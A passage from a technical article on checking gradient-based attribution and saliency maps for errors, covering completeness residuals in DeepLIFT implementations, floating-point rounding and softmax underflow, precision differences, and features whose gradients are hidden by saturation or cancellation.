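Here Aᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and the residual r should be zero apart from rounding error. The plain gradient has no such property to check. IG does, although using too few steps can also leave a residual.

The most thorough published example is *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a guide from tangermeme, a Python library for models of DNA. The guide tests tangermeme and Captum on BPNet, a model that takes 2,114 letters of DNA and predicts where a protein, here GATA2, binds. BPNet's two outputs are the total number of sequencing reads in the region (on a log scale) and their distribution over 1,000 positions. The guide inserts the strong binding pattern AGATAAG into a random sequence and uses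 20 shuffled copies of the sequence as baselines.

On the count output, tangermeme and Captum produced matching attributions, but tangermeme's residuals were at most 1.8e-7, while Captum's ranged from about −2.3 to −3.8. The discrepancy came from a custom function supplied by the user, which corrects the scores for the fact that having one letter at a DNA position excludes the other three. The corrected scores no longer sum to the change in output, and Captum computed the residual after the correction. Without the custom function, Captum's residuals were also around 1e-7. According to its documentation, Captum guarantees the residual only for the default calculation.

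Computing the residual by hand didn't work at first either, because Captum averages the scores over all the baselines before returning them, but completeness holds for each baseline separately. In the guide, supplying 20 copies of the same baseline solved this, and the residuals were then near zero.

The distribution output had a real fault. To get a single number to explain, the code multiplies each of the 1,000 logits by its softmax probability and sums the products. tangermeme did not treat the multiplication as non-linear, and it warned of residuals between 0.66 and 1.40. Registering the whole calculation as non-linear caused an error, because the DeepLIFT rule requires as many outputs as inputs and the final sum has only one output. Once the multiplication was in its own layer and the user had registered that layer, every residual fell below 1e-6.

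Both the faulty and the repaired map highlighted AGATAAG, though the faulty map's scores were much too high. With the weaker pattern GATAA, the faulty map still showed a binding site. The repaired map did not, and the model's prediction for that sequence was nearly flat. A familiar pattern in a map is therefore poor evidence that the attributions are right.

Captum returned the same faulty scores without warning. At the time, the guide's developer found no way to register a layer other than editing a dictionary inside the library. The newer code should recognize this multiplication, since it handles products of two varying tensors.

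Agreement between two implementations is stronger evidence that both are correct when they have separate origins. According to tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, its DeepLIFT code is based on Captum's, so the two can easily contain the same errors. One candidate for a more independent check is the original DeepLIFT code from the method's developers, though it doesn't support every architecture.

A residual can also come from rounding, and repeating the check in double precision separates the two causes. On a GPU, the count output's residuals rose to between 5e-6 and 9e-5, although the attributions were not systematically different. In double precision they fell below 1e-15 on both the GPU and the CPU. If a rule were missing, switching to double precision would barely change the residual. According to tangermeme, an unregistered layer routinely produces residuals above 0.01 and rounding usually produces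 residuals below 0.001, but these numbers are meaningful only relative to the change in output. In tangermeme's tests on Beluga, a larger genomics model, GPU residuals reached 5e-4 with the correct rules and between 1.8 and 12 with the ReLU rule deliberately disabled.

Some residuals far exceed any such threshold. In a Captum bug report copied by Lightrun, a user found a residual of 1,294,020 for a BERT language model that classifies film reviews. A proposed change to the softmax rule brought it to −8.5, which is still much too large to be rounding error.

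### Small models with known answers

A rule can pass the completeness check and still credit the wrong feature. Testing the rule on a model simple enough that the right scores are known in advance can expose this error. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of such models, most with weights set by hand, and reports a discrepancy in Captum's DeepLIFT.

One of their models is a linear layer followed by a softmax. Some features add the same amount to every logit, so they cannot affect the probabilities, and a good explanation should give them no attribution. The error score is higher when these shared features get large attributions. Captum's DeepLIFT had a mean score of 62.9 when applied to the probabilities, with a standard deviation of 80.5. IG and gradient × input both scored 0.000.

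Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a normalization step. The original DeepLIFT paper suggests explaining the logits instead of the probabilities and subtracting each feature's average contribution over all the classes. Captum subtracted an average when explaining the probabilities but not when explaining the logits. It also averaged over the whole batch, so one example's scores could depend on the other examples in the batch. Explaining the logits lowered the error to 0.991, and adding the proper normalization lowered it to 0.000. The shared features do change the logits, so the 0.991 isn't a bug.

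Captum's current source no longer contains the faulty normalization. However, removing it doesn't make the probability scores right. Take two logits, z₁ = a + c and z₂ = c, with a = c = 1 and a baseline of zero. The first class's probability depends only on a, and it rises from 0.5 to 0.731. Working through Captum's current rules by hand gives these attributions:

| Method | a | c (no effect) | Sum |
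|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.231 | 0 | 0.231 |
| Captum's DeepLIFT, softmax as a module | 0.1155 | 0.1155 | 0.231 |
| Captum's DeepLIFT, softmax called as a function | 0 | 0.231 | 0.231 |

All three rows satisfy completeness exactly. The module rule assigns each probability's change entirely to its own logit, and c accounts for half of z₁. The function rule first subtracts the larger logit from both, a standard trick to avoid overflow. After the subtraction, z₁ is 0 for both the input and the baseline, so the rule assigns the whole change to z₂, which depends only on c. Explaining the logit with normalization avoids both problems. The contributions of a and c are (1, 1) to z₁ and (0, 1) to z₂. Subtracting their average, (0.5, 1), from the contributions to z₁ leaves (0.5, 0).

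Known answers have to match what the method is supposed to compute. Lee and colleagues derive theirs mostly by replacing inputs with a baseline value, which is a reasonable standard but doesn't measure the same thing as a derivative. In another of their models, some features cancel the effect of others. On that model, DeepLIFT, gradient × input and IG all had an error of 0.175, against 0.055 for a method that tries many combinations of features. They attribute the larger error to gradients that are zero inside the network, so the code was probably working as designed.

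A small model can also pass because it lacks the layer that causes errors in the large one, so the test model should use the same activation layers as the real model and call them in the same way, including any reused or in-place ReLUs. Functions such as x² and ReLU(x − 10) are enough to catch most of the faults above, and they take seconds to rerun after each library update.

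## Checking for rounding and underflow

Even correct code can return a wrong gradient, because a computer rounds nearly every result it stores. A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of 2, much like scientific notation. Single precision (fp32) keeps 24 of these digits and double precision (fp64) keeps 53. Of the two common 16-bit formats, bfloat16 (bf16), which is widely used in large language models, keeps 8, and fp16 keeps 11 but covers a much smaller range. The gap between neighboring floating-point numbers grows with their size. In fp32 it is about 1.2e-7 just above 1 and about 7e-15 near 1e-7.

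### Absorption, cancellation and underflow

Absorption happens when a number is too small to change a larger number it is added to. In fp32, 1 + 3e-8 gives exactly 1, because 3e-8 is less than half the gap between 1 and the next larger number. Subtracting 1 then gives 0 instead of 3e-8, although fp32 can store 3e-8 accurately on its own.

Rounding residue comes from cancellation, the subtraction of nearly equal numbers. Suppose a pixel affects the output along two paths, and the products of the slopes along them are 3 × 0.1 and −0.3. The true derivative is zero, but in fp64 3 × 0.1 − 0.3 gives 5.6e-17 because neither 0.1 nor 0.3 has an exact binary form. The subtraction removes the digits the two terms share and leaves their rounding errors.

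The same sum happens to give exactly 0 in fp32, so a single zero is weak evidence of accuracy. With ten paths of slope 0.1 and one of slope −1, adding the terms in order leaves 1.2e-7 in fp32 and −1.1e-16 in fp64. Rounding residue typically shrinks by a factor of several hundred million or more from fp32 to fp64, whereas a true derivative of 1.2e-7 would stay the same. You can also roughly predict the residue's size by multiplying the sum of the terms' absolute values, here 2, by fp32's relative rounding error of 6e-8, which gives 1.2e-7.

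Underflow happens when a result is too close to zero for the format and becomes 0. The table gives the limits for e^−m, a quantity that appears in every softmax:

| Format | Adding e^−m to 1 has no effect above m = | e^−m leaves the normal range at m = | e^−m falls below the smallest subnormal at m = |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 5.5 | 87.3 | 92.2 |
| fp16 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| fp32 | 16.6 | 87.3 | 103.3 |
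| fp64 | 36.7 | 708.4 | 744.4 |

Papers put the fp32 underflow limit near either 88 or 103, depending on whether they count subnormal numbers. The smallest normal fp32 number is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2e-38. Subnormal numbers continue down to 2⁻¹⁴⁹, about 1.4e-45, but they have fewer significant digits the closer they get to zero. Some hardware and software replace them with zero to save time, which moves the limit back to about 88. (Overflow adds to the confusion, because e^z also becomes infinite in fp32 when z exceeds about 88.7.)

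Multiplying the output by a large power of 2 before the backward pass and dividing the gradient by it afterwards prevents much of the underflow. This scaling can't undo absorption, because a gradient that is zero stays zero after any multiplication.

### How the softmax loses the target's gradient

Absorption in the softmax can change which pixels a map highlights. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, analyze this fault in training, where the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class. They use the logit margin, which measures how far the target logit zₜ exceeds the other logits combined:

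m = zₜ − log Σ exp(zⱼ), summing over all j ≠ t

1. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(zₜ) gives pₜ = 1/(1 + e^−m).
2. The derivative of log pₜ is 1 − pₜ with respect to the target logit and −pⱼ with respect to each other logit. These derivatives sum to zero.
3. Standard code subtracts the largest logit from all of them to avoid overflow. When the target is the largest, its exponential becomes 1 and the code computes 1 + e^−m.
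4. This sum rounds to 1 once e^−m is at most half the gap above 1. Half the gap is 2⁻⁸ in bf16, 2⁻²⁴ in fp32 and 2⁻⁵³ in fp64, which correspond to margins of 8 ln 2 ≈ 5.5, 24 ln 2 ≈ 16.6 and 53 ln 2 ≈ 36.7.
5. Above that margin, the precision cliff, the code gets pₜ = 1 and a target derivative of 1 − 1 = 0. The other derivatives come from exponentials that are accurate near zero, so they stay non-zero until they underflow.

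*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts the fp32 limit slightly lower, at 23 ln 2 ≈ 16, because it assumes that 1 absorbs anything smaller than a whole gap. In fact, a number between half a gap and a whole gap rounds up. The paper also compares the target with the largest other logit instead of with all the others combined, and the two measures can differ a lot when there are many classes. Suppose 999 other logits are each 17 below the target. Each exponential is 4.1e-8, too small to change 1 in fp32, but together they make 4.1e-5, so the margin over all the others combined is only 10.1. Code that adds the small terms together first gets the right sum, while code that adds them to 1 one at a time gets exactly 1. A classifier with many classes can therefore lose some or all of the target's gradient even when this margin is below the limit.

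Barron and colleagues give the example of logits (9, −9, −9) with the first class as the target. The margin is 18 − ln 2 ≈ 17.3, just above the fp32 threshold. The true gradient of the target's log-probability is about (3.0e-8, −1.5e-8, −1.5e-8), but computing it in fp32 gives 0 for the first entry.

Barron and colleagues don't discuss saliency maps, so the following extension to pixels is not theirs. Suppose the three logits come from a linear layer with three input pixels, with biases that produce the values above. Multiplying the gradient at the logits by the layer's weights gives the gradient at the pixels:

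| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for z₁ (target) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights for z₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Weights for z₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True gradient of log p₁ | 9.1e-8 | −3.0e-8 | 0 |
| Gradient in fp32 | 0 | −3.0e-8 | −3.0e-8 |

In the correct map, pixel 1 is three times as bright as pixel 2, and pixel 3 is black. In the fp32 map, pixel 1 is black and the other two are equally bright. Pixel 3 raises every logit by the same amount, so it can't affect any probability, yet it looks as important as pixel 2. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.22 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), so rescaling can't fix the map.

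Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. They are more likely on easy tasks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognize whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one network, a ResNet-20, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input was exactly zero for all 1,000 correctly classified bubbles they tested (500 filled and 500 empty). A linear classifier trained on the same images had no zero gradients.

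Mahmood and colleagues traced two images through the last layer of a ResNet-20. The first had logits of 49.2 and −48.6 and a zero gradient. The smaller probability should be about e^−97.8 ≈ 3.4e-43, which is a subnormal number. They give it as 0, which is correct only if the software or hardware rounds subnormals to zero.

The second image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, and its gradient was not zero, even though the margin of 36.6 is far above the point where fp32 rounds the winning probability to 1. According to Barron and colleagues' analysis, the derivative with respect to the target's logit should be zero here too, and the remaining gradient comes only from the losing class's logit. A non-zero gradient therefore does not show that the softmax worked.

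Summing the gradient over the logits reveals the fault without a second run. For a probability or log-probability, the sum should be zero apart from rounding. In the three-class example, the fp32 sum is −3.0e-8, twice as large in magnitude as any single entry.

Converting the logits to fp64 before the softmax restores the missing entry up to a margin of 36.7. Converting the probability after the softmax doesn't help, because the small term is already gone. In training experiments, Liu and colleagues removed the loss spikes caused by this fault by converting only the logits and the loss. Barron and colleagues leave the largest exponential out of the sum and use `log1p`, which computes log(1 + s) accurately for tiny s. This works in every format until the exponentials underflow. An earlier version of their published code returned NaN gradients when all but one logit was effectively minus infinity,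 so any replacement softmax needs a test on extreme logits.

### Choosing the output to differentiate

A different output can avoid the problem altogether. Since log pₜ = −log(1 + e^−m), the chain rule gives

∇log pₜ = (1 − pₜ) ∇m and ∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) ∇m

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. In exact arithmetic, the maps for the probability, the log-probability and the margin differ only by a positive factor, so they look identical after rescaling. The margin has no tiny factor to lose. Its derivative is 1 for the target logit, and for each other logit it is minus that class's share of the probability the other classes hold together. These are the results for the example above:

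| Output | True gradient for pixels 1, 2, 3 | fp32 result | Does a shift common to all logits alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability or log-probability | 9.1e-8, −3.0e-8, 0 | 0, −3.0e-8, −3.0e-8 | No |
| Target logit z₁ | 3, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 1 | Yes |
| Margin m | 3, −1, 0 | 3, −1, 0 | No |
| Difference z₁ − z₂ | 3, −2, 0 | 3, −2, 0 | No |

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found hardly any visible difference between Grad-CAM maps for the probability and the log-probability, as the equations predict. They did see a difference with a path-based version of Grad-CAM, where the factor changes along the path.

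The logit is the more common choice, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), and it doesn't shrink as confidence grows. But Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise the serious objection that adding any function g(x) of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient by ∇g but leaves every probability and loss gradient the same. Someone could therefore choose g to produce almost any map. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by making a classifier's logits depend strongly on one corner of its last pooling layer without altering its predictions.

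Lerma and Lucas point out that this could happen without tampering, because two training runs could produce the same probabilities but very different logit gradients. They don't show how often it does. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit maps of ordinary networks look meaningful because each logit also acts as an unnormalized log-density, a measure of how typical an image is of the class. When they trained networks to match the real distribution of images more closely, the logit gradients became more structured. If they are right, a tidy logit map may partly show what a typical image of the class looks like, instead of what separates that class from the others.

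Lerma and Lucas generally recommend probabilities, because the training loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits. The limited benchmark evidence conflicts with this advice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities and path-based methods with logits, while results for plain gradient methods fluctuated. For a plain gradient map, the margin seems the better default, since it combines the advantages of probabilities and logits.

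The difference between two logits can explain only why the model prefers one class to the other. When there are two classes, this difference equals the margin. Mahmood and colleagues used it to repair their attacks on the ballot classifiers. When they followed the gradient of the ordinary loss, the ResNet-20 trained on unambiguous bubbles still classified every image correctly, even with no limit on how far each pixel could change. When they followed the gradient of the logit difference instead, its accuracy fell to zero.

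In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep the softmax but first divide all the logits by the top logit's lead over the runner-up, times a constant. This keeps the gradient well above the rounding error, but with three or more classes it also changes how much each competing class influences the gradient. For logits of 20, 10 and 0, the third class holds 0.005% of the probability not assigned to the first. Dividing by 10, the top logit's lead, raises that share to 27%. This hardly matters for an attack, but an explanation would then describe a less confident model.

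### Corners and ties

Rounding can also make the input to a ReLU exactly zero, where its slope is undefined. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens. They gave a small network 1,000 sets of random weights, ran it on MNIST digits, and compared the weight gradients computed with the slope at zero set to 0 and to 1.

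| | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight settings with at least one affected batch | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of all batches affected | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 0% |
| Median size of the change, relative to the gradient | 117 | 25 | – |

The effect is large but very rare, so it is unlikely to explain speckle across many maps. Flat black areas are an exception, because a filter without a bias returns exactly 0 there, and the slope at the corner, usually set to 0, can then blank the map.

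Bertoin and colleagues describe a formula that makes it easy to test whether any ReLU has an input of exactly zero. The expression ReLU(x) + s·(ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x) equals ReLU(x) for every x, but backpropagation through it gives a slope of s at zero. If replacing the ReLUs with this expression and setting s = 1 changes the saliency map, at least one input is exactly zero.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, has a similar problem when values tie. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) reports that for the maximum of (1, 1, 1, 1), PyTorch returns a gradient of (1, 0, 0, 0) with one implementation and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) with another. If a network pools the input image directly, a flat patch of sky appears as a regular grid of dots, one per window, with the first implementation and as an even gray with the second. Low precision creates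 more ties. For example, 1.001 and 1.002 both round to 1 in bf16. When pooling follows a ReLU, ties at zero usually do no harm because the ReLU's slope there is also zero.

### Low precision and differences between devices

There seems to be no published measurement of how much bf16 changes a saliency map, and no systematic one of how much gradient maps vary between runs on a GPU. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (Lee, 2026) comes closest. It compared bf16 and fp32 gradients in the language model Gemma-4, but with respect to small trainable weight matrices and the model's internal values, not its inputs. On prompts of 2,400 to 3,600 tokens containing CT images, the median cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.02 or less in the lowest third of the 12-billion-parameter version's layers and 0.98 or above in the upper half. On short text prompts, it was about 0.7 in the lowest layers, but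 padding the prompts to about 2,260 tokens lowered the median to −0.13. In another model, Qwen3.8-27B, the similarity stayed between 0.67 and 0.93 on the CT prompts.

An input gradient passes through those lowest layers, so a bf16 saliency map from Gemma-4 on a long prompt is probably unreliable. On one CT prompt, more than half of the squared gradient at layer 11 was on a single dark patch near the image border, far from the lesion. That measurement was in fp32, so more precise arithmetic would not remove the bright spot such a patch creates in a saliency map.

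Lee also traced the error to the forward pass. Running the backward pass in fp32 on values stored from a bf16 forward pass reproduced the bf16 gradient almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.996. The bf16 forward pass had changed the internal values by about 1%, and the gradient at the changed values was different. Raising the precision of the backward pass alone is therefore not enough.

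Methods that only run the model forwards are much less sensitive to numerical precision. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, made maps for 500 photographs by covering random parts of each image and recording the model's confidence. Maps made in fp16 had an average correlation of 99.999% with those made in fp32. The map quality score changed by 0.4% on average, but by 26% in the worst case.

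Converting a model to 8-bit or 4-bit integers is a different kind of change because it replaces the weights, producing another model. A changed map may be correct for that new model. In an example from *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), the Grad-CAM map of an EfficientNet-B0 spread to other parts of the image at 8 bits, and the model's confidence dropped to 0.539. The maps of VGG19 and DenseNet-161 hardly changed.

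Results can also differ between runs in the same format, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In fp32, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, but 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1. GPUs split long sums among many processors and may combine the parts in different orders. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) names two common causes: software that tries several algorithms and picks the fastest, and atomic operations, which let processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) notes that the effect on deep learning is sometimes extreme.

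*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that repeated runs on a single device usually give the same results, but two GPU generations may use different algorithms for the same matrix product. Lee's repeated fp32 gradients were identical, and the repeated bf16 gradients had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9989. Non-determinism was therefore far too small to explain the disagreement between the formats.

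The only direct report about saliency maps is anecdotal. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) describes maps from Guided IG, a variant of IG, as "starkly different" on a GPU and a CPU, but doesn't measure the difference. Guided IG chooses its path step by step from the gradients, so a small rounding difference could plausibly change the path. The paper's follow-up experiment compressed the images as JPEGs, which changes the input far more than rounding does.

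### Repeating the run

Repeating the explanation twice, first unchanged and then in fp64, tests for all of these faults. The unchanged run shows how much the map varies at the same precision, and the fp64 map has to differ from the original by more than that to be evidence of a fault.

The fp64 run should convert the stored weights and the preprocessed input. Every bf16 and fp32 number has an exact fp64 form, so the converted model computes the same function with less rounding. The forward pass must also be rerun, for the reason Lee found. An original run in fp32 may have used less precision than expected, because on recent NVIDIA GPUs PyTorch by default computes fp32 convolutions in TensorFloat-32, which stores 10 fraction bits instead of 23. Setting `torch.backends.cudnn.allow_tf32` to `False` turns this off, and `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_tf32` does the same for matrix products.

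Comparing the raw gradients, before any rescaling, usually points to a cause:

| Unchanged repeat | fp64 repeat | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Differs | Any result | Dropout still on, or a GPU operation with a varying order |
| Identical | Same values | Rounding is not the problem |
| Identical | Values shrink by several hundred million times or more | Rounding residue |
| Identical | Zeros become non-zero | Absorption or underflow |
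| Identical | Values change but keep their size | The softmax fault, a corner or tie, or a gradient very sensitive to small errors |

In the three-pixel example, the fp64 run changes pixel 1 from 0 to 9.1e-8 and pixel 3 from −3.0e-8 to 0, so one map can match more than one row. Recording the margin also helps, because above 36.7 the standard softmax fails in fp64 too, and both runs can produce the same wrong map.

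Large models may not fit in memory in fp64. Lee instead used fp32 as the reference and added noise to check that it was accurate enough. Lee multiplied every element of nearly every layer's output by 1 + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. With σ up to 10⁻⁶, about ten times the fp32 rounding error, the gradient's cosine similarity with the noise-free gradient was at least 0.99 in all 25 runs. With σ at 10⁻⁴, it fell below 0.9 in 7 of 10 runs. Rounding in fp32 was therefore harmless here, but the bf16 error of about 1% was much too large.

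If a blank area stays blank in fp64 and the margin is below 36.7, rounding is an unlikely cause, and the function is probably flat there even in exact arithmetic.

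## Finding features whose gradient is hidden

A blank area that remains after switching to double precision may still contain an important feature whose gradient is hidden. The output may have levelled off, two paths through the network may cancel each other, or the output may currently depend on a different feature. In *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) found in experiments that gradients do not necessarily identify the features that matter to a prediction.

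### Flat regions

The earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), is a clipped ramp that is exactly flat at x = 2. Smooth functions level off more gradually. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, where the slope is 5e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.034. The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but gradient × input accounts for only about 3% of that change. IG recovers all 0.993 because it averages the slope over the whole interval, including the steep part near zero.

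A function can also be flat because a feature is still too weak to affect the output much. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give the example of log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of the ReLU. At z = −10 its value and slope are both about 0.00005, but raising z to 0 increases the output to 0.69. Removing the feature would not reveal this effect, because the output changes noticeably only when z increases.

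Their remedy for language models adds second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope changes. This helps only a little in a flat region. For 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, the second-order term raises the estimated change from 0.034 to 0.118, but the true change is 0.993. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the logits are zero wherever they exist. The Taylor formula that Pramanik and colleagues cite needs the curvature at some unknown point between the two inputs, but their method measures it at the input itself. The method also masks each token (a word or part of one) and measures how much the prediction changes, which can detect a hidden feature.

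### Opposed paths

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is the same ramp as the earlier version for every x ≥ 0, and its slope at x = 2 is also zero. In the earlier version, the only ReLU is off at that point, so no gradient passes back through it. Here both ReLUs are on, and their contributions of 1 and −1 to the slope cancel.

The plain gradient and IG are the same for both versions, but guided backpropagation discards the negative slope, so it returns 0 for the first version and 1 for the second. A safer way to tell them apart is to look at the gradient with respect to the sums inside the ReLUs, which is 0 in the first version, and 1 and −1 in the second. Large gradients at an early hidden layer and tiny ones at the input therefore suggest cancellation.

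In a trained network, the slopes rarely cancel exactly. If the second ReLU has a weight of 0.98, the slope at x = 2 is 0.02, and with a weight of 1.02 it is −0.02. The output is close to 1 in both cases, so an important feature can get a faint attribution whose sign means very little.

### Unselected branches

A maximum passes its gradient only to the larger branch. In the earlier example of y = max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient and IG both give x₂ zero, which Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, call inconsistent with intuition. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, gives a different answer. It averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could switch from their baseline values to their actual ones:

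1. If x₁ switches first, y rises from 0 to 3, and x₂ then adds nothing. The effects are (3, 0).
2. If x₂ switches first, y rises to 2, and x₁ then adds 1. The effects are (1, 2).
3. The average is (2, 1).

IG's (3, 0) and the Shapley value's (2, 1) both sum to 3, so completeness can't decide between them. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) uses the name Baseline Shapley for this version of the Shapley value, in which absent features take their baseline values, and traces IG to a related rule for sharing costs. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) notes that maxima like this one arise naturally in ReLU networks, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

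The zero correctly indicates that the output does not follow x₂ at (3, 3) and that removing x₂ alone would not change the output, but it is wrong as an account of what x₂ could do without x₁, because x₂ alone produces an output of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where IG gives all the credit to x₁ and the Shapley value gives each feature half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". That is fair to both methods, but people tend to read a blank area as evidence that the model does not use it, which is false for x₂.

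*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves more generally that no saliency map can satisfy both completeness and a condition that ties each score to local importance. For example, the local condition requires a score of 0 for the ramp at x = 2, but completeness requires a score of 1.

Zhuo and Ge's own method attributes part of the output to x₂ by using a baseline of (0, 1) and a path that follows the network's gradients. Changing the baseline alone would not do this, because x₁ is also greater than x₂ − 1 at every point after the start of the straight line from (0, 1) to (3, 3).

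### Why the rest of the map brightens

Hidden gradients darken the important features, and rescaling then brightens whatever is left. Take f = 1 − exp(−5x₁) + 0.02x₂ − 0.01x₃, where x₁ is a pixel on the object and the other two are background pixels with a value of 1. The gray levels below come from dividing the absolute values by their maximum:

| x₁ | Output | Gradient for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Gray levels |
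|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 3.03, 0.02, −0.01 | 255, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.034, 0.02, −0.01 | 255, 151, 75 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 0.0002, 0.02, −0.01 | 2, 255, 127 |

The background gradients never change, but at x₁ = 2 they dominate the picture, while the pixel responsible for 99% of the output is almost black. With thousands of background pixels instead of two, the picture would look speckled. The change is visible in the raw values, whose maximum falls from 3.03 to 0.02.

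### Saturation in trained networks

In a 2016 test, the Inception image classifier recognized a photograph of a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the bright pixels in the gradient map were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out parts of those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, which reports the test, concludes that the areas were irrelevant to the classification.

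The evidence is a little weaker than it looks. Those two probabilities correspond to logit margins of 5.07 and 5.67, so removing the background nearly doubled the odds of "reflex camera". The background counted mildly against the class, and pixels that count against a class also appear bright in a map of absolute values. Blacking out an equal area of the camera would have been a useful comparison. The softmax can't have caused the bright background, because it multiplies every pixel's gradient by the same factor.

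In the paper's brightening experiment on 30 random ImageNet photographs, the probability of the top class levelled off for every image, even when it ended well below 1. The logits and the values in the inner layers also levelled off, so the softmax was not the only cause. The authors suggest that gradients flatten only after the network has learned a feature well, which would explain how an accurate network can be so saturated.

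They found the same pattern in an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time, trained to predict the next word. They took 20 passages and scaled the vectors that represent the first ten words from zero to full size. In all but one passage, the predicted word's probability started near zero and was flat by the end. In one example, the network gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The word "more" had an IG score of 0.66 but a gradient score of −0.0009, and "claimed" had the largest gradient score. The extent of saturation varies a lot between networks. In one that predicts whether molecules bind to a protein, the flat stretch covered only about the last tenth of the path.

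These curves show less about individual features than they seem to, because a curve is also flat when large positive and negative contributions cancel.

Miglani and colleagues measured both the curve and the gradients for 2,500 ImageNet images, using logits and a gray baseline. They split the path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise and computed IG separately on the two parts:

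| Network | Where the logit completes 90% of its rise | Size of IG from the flat part, relative to the rising part |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 |

The flat part accounts for only a tenth of the change in the logit, but it contributes more to the IG map than the rising part does, because it is long and its gradients, though smaller, are far from zero. Maps from the flat part also looked much noisier. Dropping that part improved the ranking of pixels in deletion tests on all three networks, which suggests that much of the noise in IG maps comes from saturated stretches.

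### Networks with known answers

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four LSTMs by hand so that the right answers were known in advance. Two of the LSTMs check whether a string of letters contains any of the patterns ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other letters in between. They classify every string identically, but one counts letters and the other moves between a fixed set of states.

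In the counting network, each relevant letter adds v = tanh(u) to a counter, and u controls how saturated the network is. Hao applied explanation methods to the string accb, in which a and the final b form a pattern, for values of u from 0.6 to 64. At u = 8, gradient × input gave zero for every letter, although the score for the correct answer was almost the same as at u = 4 (0.762 versus 0.761). IG still gave nonzero scores at u = 64.

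For a single unit, the slope of tanh(ux) at x = 1 falls from 0.005 when u = 4 to 0.000004 when u = 8 and about 10⁻⁵³ when u = 64. Single precision would round the last value to zero, but correcting the rounding would not make the map more useful.

Hao also deleted the highest-scoring letter, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until no pattern remained. A good method needs few deletions. These are the average shares of the string that each method had to delete, over 100 strings:

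| Method | Counting network | State-based network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| IG | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Deleting each letter in turn (occlusion) | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

IG found hidden features almost perfectly on one network but hardly better than chance on the other, so integrating along a path does not guarantee finding them.

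Hao's fourth network predicts the next closing bracket, and every gradient method, including IG, returned only zeros for it. Hao attributes this to extreme saturation, which is enough to explain the plain gradient's zeros but not all of IG's, because completeness rules out an all-zero map whenever the output differs between the baseline and the input. At least some of IG's zeros must be numerical errors, probably because the output jumped between two of the points where the software sampled the path.

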